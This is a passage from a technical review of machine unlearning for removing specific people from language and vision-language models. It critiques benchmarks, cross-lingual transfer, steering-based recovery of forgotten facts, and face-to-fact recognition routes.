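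The facts come from a January 2023 copy of Wikipedia and cover people in technology, tennis players and actors. Each fact about a person serves as the description for every other fact about them, so someone with five facts provides 20 questions. To compare famous people with obscure ones, Maharjan and Liu calculated

popularity = 0.5·V + 0.3·R + 0.2·L

where V, R and L are the person's ranks within their field for page views, number of references and length of article, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The upper tier is the top 10% of each field, and the lower tier is the bottom 10% of those whose articles have at least 15 sentences.

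| Field | People in the upper tier | People in the lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 39 | 173 |
| Tennis | 25 | 120 |
| Acting | 20 | 104 |

Even the people in the lower tier have substantial Wikipedia articles and are probably better known than most people who would ask to be removed.

Maharjan and Liu revised the benchmark twice because models were using shortcuts. In the first version, a model could match "she" in the question to the only woman among the options. After the researchers replaced pronouns with "the subject", models could still use dates, or phrases such as "Best Actress". In the final version, the wrong options are people of the same gender and popularity tier as the target, and within 25 years of the target.

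Even before any unlearning, models answered these questions less accurately than the same questions with the name put back. Removing the name lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% on the upper tier in technology and from 77.6% to 56.9% on lower-tier actors. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 62.0% on the upper tier in technology but stayed at 56.7% on the lower tier. A wrong answer to a question without a name therefore doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the person, and each result needs to be compared with the original model's.

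### ShadowBench after unlearning

Maharjan and Liu then used output-level training to make two models forget Elon Musk. The training set had 300 questions and answers, all containing his name. They tested only on questions that the original model had solved by identifying him, so it scored 100% by design. They measured how often the unlearned model's written reasoning still contained his name. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term, and they also added a retain term to NPO.

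| Model and method | Correct about Musk | Reasoning names Musk | Correct about related people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient difference | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% |

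After unlearning, Qwen still identified Musk from almost every description and answered most questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Given a description that mentioned the founder of the Boring Company, the unlearned model named Musk and then matched him to SolarCity. Unlearning removed much more from Llama, but it also removed about half or more of the model's knowledge of related people.

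The unlearning was less successful than Maharjan and Liu suggest. Gradient ascent lowered the word overlap between Qwen's answers to direct questions about Musk and the correct answers only from 0.311 to 0.272. NPO lowered it to 0.112, but overlap on questions that the model should still answer fell almost as much, from 0.272 to 0.102. The models assigned far lower probabilities to the original answers about Musk, and the researchers rejected versions that still gave his name when asked directly. Still, some of the leakage may have occurred because the unlearning was incomplete, rather than because the models were especially vulnerable to descriptions.

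The instructions also tell the model to work out whom the question describes, and they include an example that names Marie Curie. Both make Musk's name more likely to appear in the reasoning. The finding that the model can still identify him holds, but a user who asks an ordinary question might see his name less often.

Maharjan and Liu tested whether Qwen relies on the name by taking 50 questions it had answered correctly and telling it not to mention the name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. The name evidently helps, but the instruction itself may also have disrupted the reasoning. Banning an unrelated word would be a useful control.

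They repeated the NPO experiment on Qwen with people from every field and tier.

| Field | Upper tier, correct | Upper tier, named | Lower tier, correct | Lower tier, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Acting | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

For popular people, the name reappeared in 74% to 92% of cases. The figures for the upper tier in technology are the same as those for Musk, so he may be the only person in that group, and the other groups may be just as small. For actors, the model named the person in 76.7% of cases but answered only 36.6% correctly. It seems that the model could still get from a description to the name but had largely lost the ability to get from the name to other facts, as one would expect from training on questions that contain the name.

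For obscure people, the name never appeared, but the model still answered 60% to 90% of questions correctly. Maharjan and Liu conclude that the model links one attribute directly to another without identifying the person. They consider this the more serious privacy risk because a name filter would miss it. But the model may instead be using clues in the wording. For example, two facts about a little-known chip designer might both mention chips. Keeping only questions that the original model solved would favor questions with such clues. Testing a model that had never learned about these people would distinguish between the two explanations.

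All of these experiments used output-level training, so they don't show how well editing the model's representation of the person would work. Mahmood and colleagues got better results on prompts that left out the name, such as one about a pop singer with re-recorded albums, but their training penalized the name directly.

### Training on the other routes

An obvious remedy is to add aliases, descriptions and reversed questions to the training or editing examples. Aliases are the easiest to cover because most people have only a few. Descriptions are much harder, because seventy facts about a person make 2,415 descriptions of two facts each and many more of three. A developer would have to train on some descriptions and test whether the forgetting carries over to the rest.

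For reversed questions, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes an edit that uses keys from both sides of a statement. An update fitted to one key may not activate when the question starts from the other side. The method is for diffusion language models, which can fill in hidden words in any order. For Tom Cruise, the equivalent would be to edit what the model stores under both "Cruise" and "Pfeiffer".

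The second edit changes the model's information about his mother. As with the prompts about Jackie Chan, sentences that begin with her name all share one key, so the new value has to leave out her son and preserve everything else about her. If the new value produces "unknown" instead, the edit removes her as well.

### Removing connected facts

Editing both sides of a fact doesn't stop the model from deducing it from other facts. Qian and colleagues' multi-hop questions relied on this kind of deduction. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a family as an example. A model might forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but still know that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier's child is Wyatt. Deep unlearning means also removing enough of these supporting facts that the model can no longer deduce the target fact.

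Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, developed a way to choose which supporting facts to remove. Their method, DUMIC, has three steps:

1. Search for chains of facts that connect the two ends of the target fact. The search uses the model's answers and also names decoded from its middle layers, which can reveal connections that the answers don't mention.
2. Keep only chains that really imply the target and whose facts the model knows.
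3. Find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain, and unlearn it together with the target.

The last step minimizes

cost(C) = Σ u(t), summed over the facts t in C

where C must contain at least one fact from every chain and u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings. If the model is 95% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% confident that he is Ginny's, the method removes the second fact. If their mother Molly provides another chain, it has to remove one of her links too.

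Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, using facts from the Harry Potter books. They report that DUMIC made facts much harder to recover than removing the target facts alone did, and did less damage than removing every supporting fact.

This still affects other people, because it hides a fact about Ron by removing a true fact about Arthur and Ginny. DUMIC prioritizes removing facts with lower model confidence, which probably tend to concern less famous people. Removing a film star this way could mostly affect the model's information about the star's relatives.

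Some of this loss is unavoidable, since "Stephen King wrote *The Shining*" is a fact about both the book and him. Deep unlearning could also conflict with RWKU's neighbor questions, such as the one about Jack Torrance. A model that knows who plays Torrance can identify the film, and if it still connects the film to the book's author, it can identify King.

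## Whether forgetting a person carries over to other languages

Stephen King's name is Стивен Кинг in Russian and 斯蒂芬·金 in Chinese. The three versions share almost no tokens, but the model may turn them into similar vectors, as it may with an alias. If it does, removing this shared representation should remove him in every language. Training on English answers may not remove him in other languages, because it can succeed by making only the English words less likely.

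In an early case, a model trained to forget Harry Potter could still answer questions about him in Russian. This is weak evidence about representations, because the model had probably also read about Harry Potter in Russian and may have stored those facts separately.

Later experiments control what a model learns in each language, but they mostly use invented authors or general knowledge. The main evidence on real people comes from Mahmood and colleagues, who tested music acts and found that asking for an answer in another language still recovered the person about a third of the time.

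### When the languages converge

Researchers often describe multilingual models as having three stages. Early layers process the words of the input language, middle layers represent meaning in much the same way for every language, and late layers turn that meaning into words of the output language. If this is right, training that changes only the late layers leaves the shared representation of meaning intact.

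Whether removing a person carries over to other languages depends partly on whether the model adds the facts about them before or after the languages converge. The entity cell for "Paris" responds to the name in several scripts, which suggests that some names converge very early. But Hochman and colleagues found that facts in Llama 3.1 8B are ready by about layer 5 on average, and *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) places that model's language-neutral layers between 8 and 23. If the early lookup is still partly specific to one language, an edit made with English prompts could miss Стивен Кинг (Stephen King). However, the range of 8 to 23 comes from whole questions, and the vectors for a name may converge sooner.

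### Forgetting authors in five languages

The most detailed study of transfer, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026), translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. These languages help separate the effects of ancestry and script, because German shares both with English, Russian only ancestry, Turkish only script, and Chinese neither.

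They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the facts, then used DPO to make it prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers about two authors. They repeated the unlearning with five random choices of authors. A second model scored whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and people agreed with its judgments 89% of the time. The table shows the scores for a model fine-tuned on the facts in all five languages.

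| Language of unlearning | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| English | 7 | 92 | 50 | 78 | 43 |
| Chinese | 84 | 10 | 82 | 79 | 79 |
| German | 56 | 92 | 11 | 76 | 64 |
| Russian | 82 | 93 | 82 | 12 | 81 |
| Turkish | 63 | 95 | 65 | 86 | 5 |
| English, Chinese and Russian | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 17 |

Unlearning in English roughly halved the scores in German and Turkish but hardly affected Chinese. A shared script seems to matter more than a shared language family. When both languages used the Latin alphabet, unlearning in one lowered the score in the other by 37 points on average, compared with 12 points for all other pairs.

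Xiang and colleagues also conclude that forgetting spreads more from languages common in the training text, namely English and Chinese. The results for this model support that only for English. Unlearning in Chinese lowered scores in the other languages by 14 points on average, less than unlearning in German or Turkish did.

Unlearning in English, Chinese and Russian together removed most of the facts in German and Turkish too. But it used three times as many training examples as unlearning in one language, which could explain part of the improvement.

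Transfer was stronger in Gemma 2 9B, though this result comes from a single run. Unlearning in English lowered the German score from 97 to 27 and the Turkish score from 82 to 6, but the Chinese score only from 90 to 79. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise reports that forgetting in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken greatly across languages and scripts. Transfer between two languages also differs depending on which one the unlearning was done in.

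### Late changes that steering can undo

To see where unlearning changes the model, Xiang and colleagues gave the same question to the model before and after unlearning and compared the two vectors at each layer:

similarity = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h is the vector before unlearning and h′ is the vector after, and a similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction. In Qwen, the two vectors stayed nearly the same through about the first two-thirds of the layers and then diverged sharply. The early drop in similarity was slightly larger for Chinese than for the other languages.

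This fits the idea that output-level training mainly disrupts the last steps toward an answer. But the researchers measured the vector at the end of the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the vector at the author's name changed. Even unrelated questions have quite similar vectors in these models, so a small drop in similarity could matter. When the researchers plotted the vectors along their two main directions of variation, those for Chinese questions had clearly separated by layer 10.

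Their steering experiment gives stronger evidence that the facts survive. They made another copy of the model forget different authors, and averaged the resulting change in its vectors at each layer. They then subtracted this average direction g from the vectors of the original unlearned model while it ran:

h ← h − α‖h‖·g

The constant α sets the strength of the subtraction. Because g was computed from other authors, it could not supply the missing answers. Subtracting it still recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, while random directions of the same size recovered much less. Directions computed from English questions also restored answers in the other four languages. Subtracting g also worked in Gemma after gradient ascent and NPO, so the result doesn't depend on training the model to say "I don't know".

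The researchers chose the α and layers that recovered the most forgotten answers, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker would typically achieve. An attacker would also need access to the model's internal vectors. Still, so much of the knowledge returned without retraining that unlearning cannot have removed it from the weights.

### Training one language-neutral layer

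Li and colleagues tried to make forgetting carry over to other languages by training a single layer in the shared part of the model. They used general knowledge, aiming to remove high-school chemistry while keeping history and law. They first fine-tuned each model on questions about all these subjects in every language they tested.

They used two measures to find suitable layers. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether the questions that resemble each other in one language also resemble each other in another. A layer qualifies if its CKA is at least the average over all layers. The other measure detects whether vectors group by language:

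language specificity = (similarity of different questions in the same language) − (similarity of different questions in different languages)

A value near zero means that a question's language hardly affects where its vector lies. A layer qualifies if its value is no more than a chosen multiple of the lowest value in the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the multiple was 2.5, and layers 8 to 23 qualified. The researchers chose a different multiple for each model after looking at its curves, so the boundaries depend partly on their judgment.

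They then applied RMU to one layer at a time, training only on English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives average accuracy in the four languages left out of training (German, French, Hindi and Italian).

| Layer of Llama trained | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 31.8% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 46.8% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| 30 | 71.5% | 51.5% |

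Training layer 2 removed the chemistry but also nearly everything else in these languages. Accuracy on history and law stayed at 63% in English but fell to 1% in German. Early layers process the words of any text, and the loss used to preserve history and law was applied only in the three training languages. Training layer 30 had almost no effect, even in English, because earlier layers have already retrieved the answer and little computation remains.

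This last result doesn't necessarily conflict with Xiang and colleagues' finding that unlearning acts mainly in late layers. Li and colleagues changed one layer near the end of the model, while Xiang and colleagues trained the whole model and saw changes build up over roughly its last third.

Layers 9 and 16 worked well, and layer 9 worked about as well when the researchers trained on German, French and Italian and tested on the other languages. It is less clear that the model lost its knowledge of chemistry. The chemistry questions normally have four options, so a model that knew no chemistry would get about a quarter right by guessing. An accuracy near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers to them.

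The internal measurements support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues used vocabulary projection to estimate the probability of the correct answer inside the model. In English it was 23% before the model learned these questions, 29% afterward and 1.5% after unlearning at layer 9. They take this as evidence of genuine erasure, but erasing what the model had learned should have returned the probability to about 23%.

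The effect of layer choice is also less consistent than the Llama results suggest. With SimNPO, training layer 2 did little damage: average accuracy on history and law was 55.3%, compared with 58.6% for layer 9. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two measures selected layers 19 to 24, but training layer 19 left chemistry accuracy at 15.8%. Training layer 12, outside that range, left it at only 1.6%, with slightly more damage to history and law. These exceptions add to the general doubts about localization, although training near the middle still worked better than training near the output.

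For comparison, Li and colleagues applied gradient ascent to all of Llama's layers. Training in English alone lowered chemistry accuracy from 86% to 28% in English but left it between 43% and 55% in the other languages. Training in three languages either failed to remove the chemistry knowledge or cut average accuracy on history and law to 20%. Because this baseline uses a different loss, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing one layer. Applying RMU or SimNPO to the whole model would be a fairer comparison.

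### When too much carries over

A low score in another language can also mean that the model has become worse at answering in that language. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, using facts about recent events and other Wikipedia topics. They paired each topic to forget with a similar one to keep, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton. They taught Llama 3.1 8B about both topics in ten languages, then trained it to forget the first topic in one language at a time. The table shows word overlap with the correct answers, averaged over the ten languages used for unlearning.

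| Model | Forgotten facts, same language | Forgotten facts, other languages | Related facts, same language | Related facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never taught the forgotten facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

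Shao and colleagues describe the transfer as incomplete because scores on the forgotten facts were higher in the other languages. But on average those scores were below those of a model that had never learned the facts. The bigger problem is that NPO preserved related facts in the language used for unlearning but lost about half of them in the others. A developer who checked the neighbor score only in English would miss this loss.

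Xiang and colleagues found almost no such damage, but they removed only two of 200 authors, whereas Shao and colleagues removed half of the facts they had taught. Removing one person is closer to what Xiang and colleagues did. Even so, a retain set in several languages would be a sensible precaution.

### Names in different scripts

The spelling of the name may partly explain why script matters. English and Turkish text can spell an author's name identically, so training on one language directly affects the tokens used in the other. In Russian or Chinese, the name consists of different tokens, which the model has to merge and connect to the same person in its early layers.

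Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated TOFU into several languages and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters, to vary the script while keeping the language the same. Forgetting in English carried over better to romanized Hindi than to Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script. Forgetting in romanized Hindi carried over to Devanagari better than forgetting in English did. Chinese showed similar trends.

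The script therefore seems to have its own effect. But the experiment changed the script of whole questions and answers, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from the name. Models are also trained on less romanized Hindi than Hindi in Devanagari, and facts learned in an unfamiliar spelling may be easier to disrupt.

Translation can change a name even when the alphabet stays the same. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) machine-translated TOFU into ten languages, and the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti became "Al-Koweïtien" in a French question. After unlearning in English, Aya-Expanse 8B said in English that he had won a made-up prize, but in French it still named the correct one, the Prix Goncourt. The altered surname may have helped the French answer survive, but it can't be the whole explanation, because unlearning in French did remove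 the correct answer in English.

RWKU is a poor test of whether forgetting carries over to other scripts, because its foreign-language questions are in French, German and Spanish, where "Stephen King" normally keeps its spelling. A better test would be to edit the early MLP layers using only the English name, then ask about King in Russian and Chinese. Comparing the vectors at the last token of each version of his name, before and after the edit, would show whether the edit had reached a shared representation.

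### People known mainly in one language

A local politician may appear often in Turkish text and almost never in English. The closest evidence on such cases comes from models that Xiang and colleagues taught in a single language. After Qwen learned about a set of authors only in Turkish, it scored 99 on questions in Turkish and 11 on the same questions in English. A developer who tested the model only in English could conclude that there was little to remove.

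Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points. The researchers suggest that English questions reach the shared representation even when the model can't express the answer in English. In support of this, a model taught only in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when told to answer in English.

It also lowered the score of a model taught only in German by 41 points. The effect was much weaker for Russian and Chinese. The score fell by 10 points for a model taught only in Russian and did not change for one taught only in Chinese. Gemma's scores fell more in these two languages, by 60 and 42 points respectively, but each result comes from a single run. For now, it is safest to unlearn and test both in English and in the language in which the person is best known.

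### Languages with little training data

Unlearning in a language with little training data often affects only that language. When Li and colleagues used gradient ascent in Hindi alone, chemistry accuracy fell from 64% to 2% in Hindi but stayed the same in the other six languages. Shao and colleagues found a similar imbalance with gradient ascent plus a retain term. The overlap on the forgotten facts was still 0.519 in English after unlearning in Bengali, but only 0.009 in Bengali after unlearning in English.

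The amount of data doesn't fully determine the direction of transfer, however. Farashah and colleagues found that unlearning in Russian reduced the probability of the correct answers in English to 20% of its earlier level, while unlearning in English reduced it only to 38% in Russian. Across their ten languages, similarity of grammar predicted transfer better than similarity of sounds, but the correlation was modest, at 0.35 to 0.40.

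Average scores can also hide facts that remain available in some language. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, therefore propose a measure that follows each fact separately:

persistence(A, B) = (facts forgotten in A but still answered in B) / (facts forgotten in A)

Suppose a model answers half of the questions about a person when asked in English, and half when asked in Bengali. If it answers the same half in both languages, the other half of the facts are inaccessible in either language, and the persistence is 0. If the two halves do not overlap, the persistence is 1, and someone who asks in both languages can recover all the facts.

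## Forgetting a person in models that read both images and text

A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, can recognize the actor Robin Williams from a photograph and answer questions about his life without being given his name in any language. Removing him from such a model means blocking the route from his face as well as the route from his name.

### From a photograph to a fact

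Many vision-language models, including the LLaVA family, attach a vision encoder to an existing language model. The encoder is a separate network that turns patches of the photograph into vectors. A projector then converts these vectors into a form the language model can read:

H = W·g(X)

Here X is the photograph, g is the encoder, W is the projector and H is a list of image tokens (576 in LLaVA). The language model processes the image tokens in the same layers as the question's tokens.

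The encoder itself may recognize famous people. LLaVA uses an encoder from the CLIP family. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that responded to a person's face, to drawings of the person and to the written name. These neurons resemble entity cells, but they are outside the language model, so editing its MLP layers would not change them.

To say who Williams was married to from a photograph, a model has to recognize his face and then recall, for example, that he married Marsha Garces. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) reports that models can often do each step alone but fail to combine them. Its dataset, PopVQA, has 15,395 entities with photographs, 64% of them celebrities and the rest landmarks, paintings and logos. Each model was tested only on entities it could name from the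 picture.

| Model | Entities recognized | Correct, given the photograph | Correct, given the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

A common mistake was to answer a question about someone's spouse or parent with that person's own name. The model had identified the person but had not gone on to recall the relative.

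The gap also appears for things other than people. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that accuracy fell from 84.7% to 42.1% when models saw objects, dishes and landmarks instead of reading their names. Newer models still have the gap. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports drops of about 8 to 28 points on cultural concepts, with the largest for GPT-5.2, though some of the decline may come from models failing to recognize the concept at all.

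### Recognized too late

Cohen and colleagues looked for the layer at which a person's identity passes from the image tokens to the rest of the prompt. They asked a model to name the person in one photograph, and at a chosen layer replaced the image vectors with those from a photograph of someone else. If the model then named the second person, the first person's identity had not yet fully passed to the rest of the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the answer switched abruptly from the second person to the first when the vectors were replaced at about layer 20. In two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the switch came at about layer 17 with one vision encoder and layer 24 with another. When the prompt gives the person's name as text, Llama has usually retrieved the facts about them much earlier, by about layer 5.

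*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to this delay. By the time the model identifies the person in a photograph, its early lookup layers have already run. The researchers tested 14 vision-language models on 1,000 questions each, comparing each model with either the language model it was built from or the same model given text. Eleven did worse with images. LLaVA-MORE, which uses Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 41% to 23%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell only from 30% to 28% and Gemma 3 12B stayed at 40%.

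They then estimated how much each layer contributed to correct answers. With names, all the models followed the usual pattern, in which early layers contribute at the name and later layers at the end of the prompt. With images, only the later layers contributed in the three LLaVA models they examined, whereas both contributed in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Consistent with this, linear probes could identify what an image showed from the first layers onward in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but only from the middle or late layers in LLaVA. The probes distinguished 50 kinds of object, so this result may not hold for faces.

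To test this causally, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that the original language model answered correctly and LLaVA got wrong, then copied the early MLP outputs for the name from the language model into LLaVA. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. The difference supports their explanation but probably overstates the effect, because they chose the position by how much it favored the language model's answer.

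The delay may also come more from passing the identity on than from recognizing the face. Cohen and colleagues froze the image vectors as they came from the encoder, so that the first 20 layers could read but not change them. Of the two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one still recognized almost half of its entities and the other over 30%. Yet the gap between photographs and names was just as large for entities that the models could recognize this early. Venhoff and colleagues' probes read the vectors at the question's tokens, so they can't separate late recognition from late transfer. Either would affect an edit to the early layers in much the same way.

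### What this means for edits to the early layers

In the early layers of a LLaVA model, a photograph of Williams probably doesn't produce anything like the key at the end of his name. An edit made with MEMIT or CAE would therefore not take effect when the model is shown the photograph, and the model could still recall whatever facts it associates with his face. LLaVA-MORE's 23% suggests that these could be a substantial share of the facts.

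Models that write the person's name before answering are an exception. Prompting models to reason in writing raised accuracy on images from 28% to 37% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 36% to 48% in Pixtral-12B. As with a description, writing the name lets the edit take effect but reveals who the person is.

Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL are more promising. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models false statements about celebrities, buildings and artworks, then asked about the same subjects by name or by picture. Disabling five neighboring MLP layers at the image tokens made the models rely less on what they had learned in training. The effect was largest in early layers for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and in layers 9 to 14 for Ministral 3 8B. These layers therefore also supply stored facts about people in photographs.

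But hundreds of image tokens may produce keys quite unlike the one at "Williams". The obvious remedy would be to add keys from several photographs to the forget set. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of how well a name-based removal carries over to photographs in these models. The nearest evidence is about generating images. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), MEMIT's edits succeeded 34% to 77% of the time in text but appeared in generated images only 6% to 17% of the time.

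In an older study, *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) traced LLaVA's answers about images to MLP layers 1 to 4, and corrected facts by editing such layers. This seems to contradict the late-recognition account, but they corrupted the question and left the image alone, for example by replacing "this place" with "Paris city". Their tracing therefore shows that early layers matter for the words that refer to the picture, but doesn't show when the model identifies what is in it. Those words could still be a useful place to edit, since a question about a photograph usually contains a phrase like "this person". The edit would have to avoid affecting other people the phrase can refer to.

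An instruction in the prompt to forget someone might work less well when the user supplies a picture instead of a name. Paraselli and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for celebrities' occupations with a false statement in the prompt. The model still gave the answer from training 26% of the time when given a name and 61% of the time when given a photograph. However, the researchers tested false facts, not instructions to forget.

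### The face, the facts or the link

A developer could try to remove the model's ability to recognize the person's face, its knowledge about the person, or the link between the two. The main benchmarks differ in which of these they measure.

- MLLMU-Bench covers the facts, reached by photograph or by name. According to *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), it has 500 invented people and 153 public figures, with at least seven questions of each kind per person. It also includes other photographs of the people to be forgotten.
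- FIUBench covers the link from a face to private facts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes 400 synthetic faces with invented health records, criminal histories and phone numbers.
- CLEAR covers both the link from face to name and the facts in text. Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, gave TOFU's 200 invented authors computer-generated faces.
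- UMU-Bench has 653 profiles and, as *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) explains, focuses on whether forgetting is consistent between text and images.

Dontsov and colleagues tested 11 unlearning methods and found that training on text and images together worked better than training on either alone. DPO lowered the score on forgotten authors from 0.35 to 0.22, close to the 0.19 of a model that had never learned about them, and did little damage to the score on retained authors. Four methods, including gradient ascent and RMU, reduced the score on retained authors to zero. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small changes in learning rate or batch size often made models collapse on CLEAR.

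Among the methods, MMUnlearner removes the link and deliberately keeps the facts. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, define success as failing to recognize the person in a picture while still answering text questions about them. The method estimates how important each weight is from its squared gradient, and allows the forgetting loss to change a weight only if

(importance for the target's photographs) / (importance for everything to be kept) ≥ 1

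The knowledge to be kept includes text facts about the target. An earlier method, Single Image Unlearning, has the same goal. MANU instead aims to remove both recognition of the target's face and the facts about them, by pruning neurons in the model's vision and language parts that matter more for the target than for other people.

Methods from 2026 mostly refine the removal of the link between a person's face and facts about them. *AIM* (2026) suppresses names and occupations tied to a face but still lets the model describe the same photograph. It needs no pictures of other people when a removal request arrives, which is useful if the developer no longer has them. *SIEVE* (2026) suppresses facts that the model reaches from a face. In one of its examples, the model still identified a pictured person as an architect after each of three earlier methods. After SIEVE, it gave a false occupation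 instead, "marine biologist".

When a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning needs to be checked separately from the answer, because it can reveal facts about the person. *LEMUR* (2026) measures how often this happens. In one 7-billion-weight model, gradient ascent with a retain term lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people from 59% to 41%, but the reasoning still leaked information 47% of the time, down from 61%.

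### Testing the whole person

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* covers more routes than these benchmarks do. Its researchers created 60 invented people, each with 25 attributes and about 24 images: six views of the face, four fingerprints, and 14 documents and pictures of activities or relationships. They taught these profiles to six models using 10,050 direct questions, then tested them with 4,860 questions in four families:

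- Attribute access means recalling a fact from a name, face or fingerprint.
- Identity access means naming the person from a fact, a document or an image. Some of the documents have the name masked.
- Identity binding means confirming that two items, such as two photographs or a face and a document, belong to the same person.
- Identity reconstruction means combining clues about relationships, for example to name someone the person knows.

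The questions are split by identity, so every question about a removed person counts as a forget question. The researchers removed one or five people, using seven methods. Five of these are gradient ascent with and without a retain term, NPO, MANU and MMUnlearner. The other two are KL minimization, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing answers about other people, and R2MU, which targets the representations behind written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B still answered correctly after they removed five people.

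| Model or method | Attribute access | Identity access | Binding | Reconstruction | Attribute access, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 8 | 14 | 0 | 29 | 8 |
| After learning them | 99 | 70 | 65 | 71 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 92 | 69 | 65 | 73 | 99 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 78 | 60 | 55 | 62 | 82 |
| KL minimization | 99 | 68 | 58 | 71 | 100 |
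| NPO | 97 | 70 | 63 | 71 | 100 |
| MANU | 99 | 70 | 63 | 71 | 100 |
| MMUnlearner, language part | 14 | 20 | 78 | 33 | 64 |
| MMUnlearner, vision part | 20 | 15 | 10 | 31 | 63 |
| MMUnlearner, both parts | 21 | 23 | 35 | 33 | 65 |
| R2MU | 9 | 14 | 0 | 36 | 8 |

Most methods removed very little. They ran for only one pass through the data, so stronger settings might have done more. R2MU erased the profiles of all 60 people. Only MMUnlearner was selective, but the model still lost about a third of its facts about everyone else.

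The researchers emphasize that reconstruction still works when direct questions fail. For the 8B model, this is mostly an artifact of guessing, because MMUnlearner lowered its reconstruction score to between 31% and 33%, close to the 29% it scored before learning about anyone. The evidence from Qwen3-VL-4B is much stronger. After MMUnlearner changed its language part, attribute access fell from 99% to 45%, but reconstruction stayed at 76%, far above the 24% it scored before learning the profiles. The results for the 2B model are hard to use because its reconstruction score before learning is 27% in the experiment that removed five people and 57% in the one that removed one, although nearly all the remaining people are the same.

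Binding is the least reliable of the four. The correct answer to every binding question is "yes", and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to all 480 before it had learned about any of these people. In Qwen3-VL-2B, MMUnlearner raised binding for the forgotten people from 43% to between 70% and 93%, which the researchers interpret as unlearning making one privacy risk worse. But binding also rose for the people it should have left alone, from 34% to between 54% and 74%, so the model may simply have become more inclined to say yes. That doesn't fully explain the results in the 8B model, where changing the language part raised binding for the forgotten people and lowered it for the others, though the rise was only five questions out of 40. Testing the models on pairs of photographs showing different people would show whether they were just saying yes more often.

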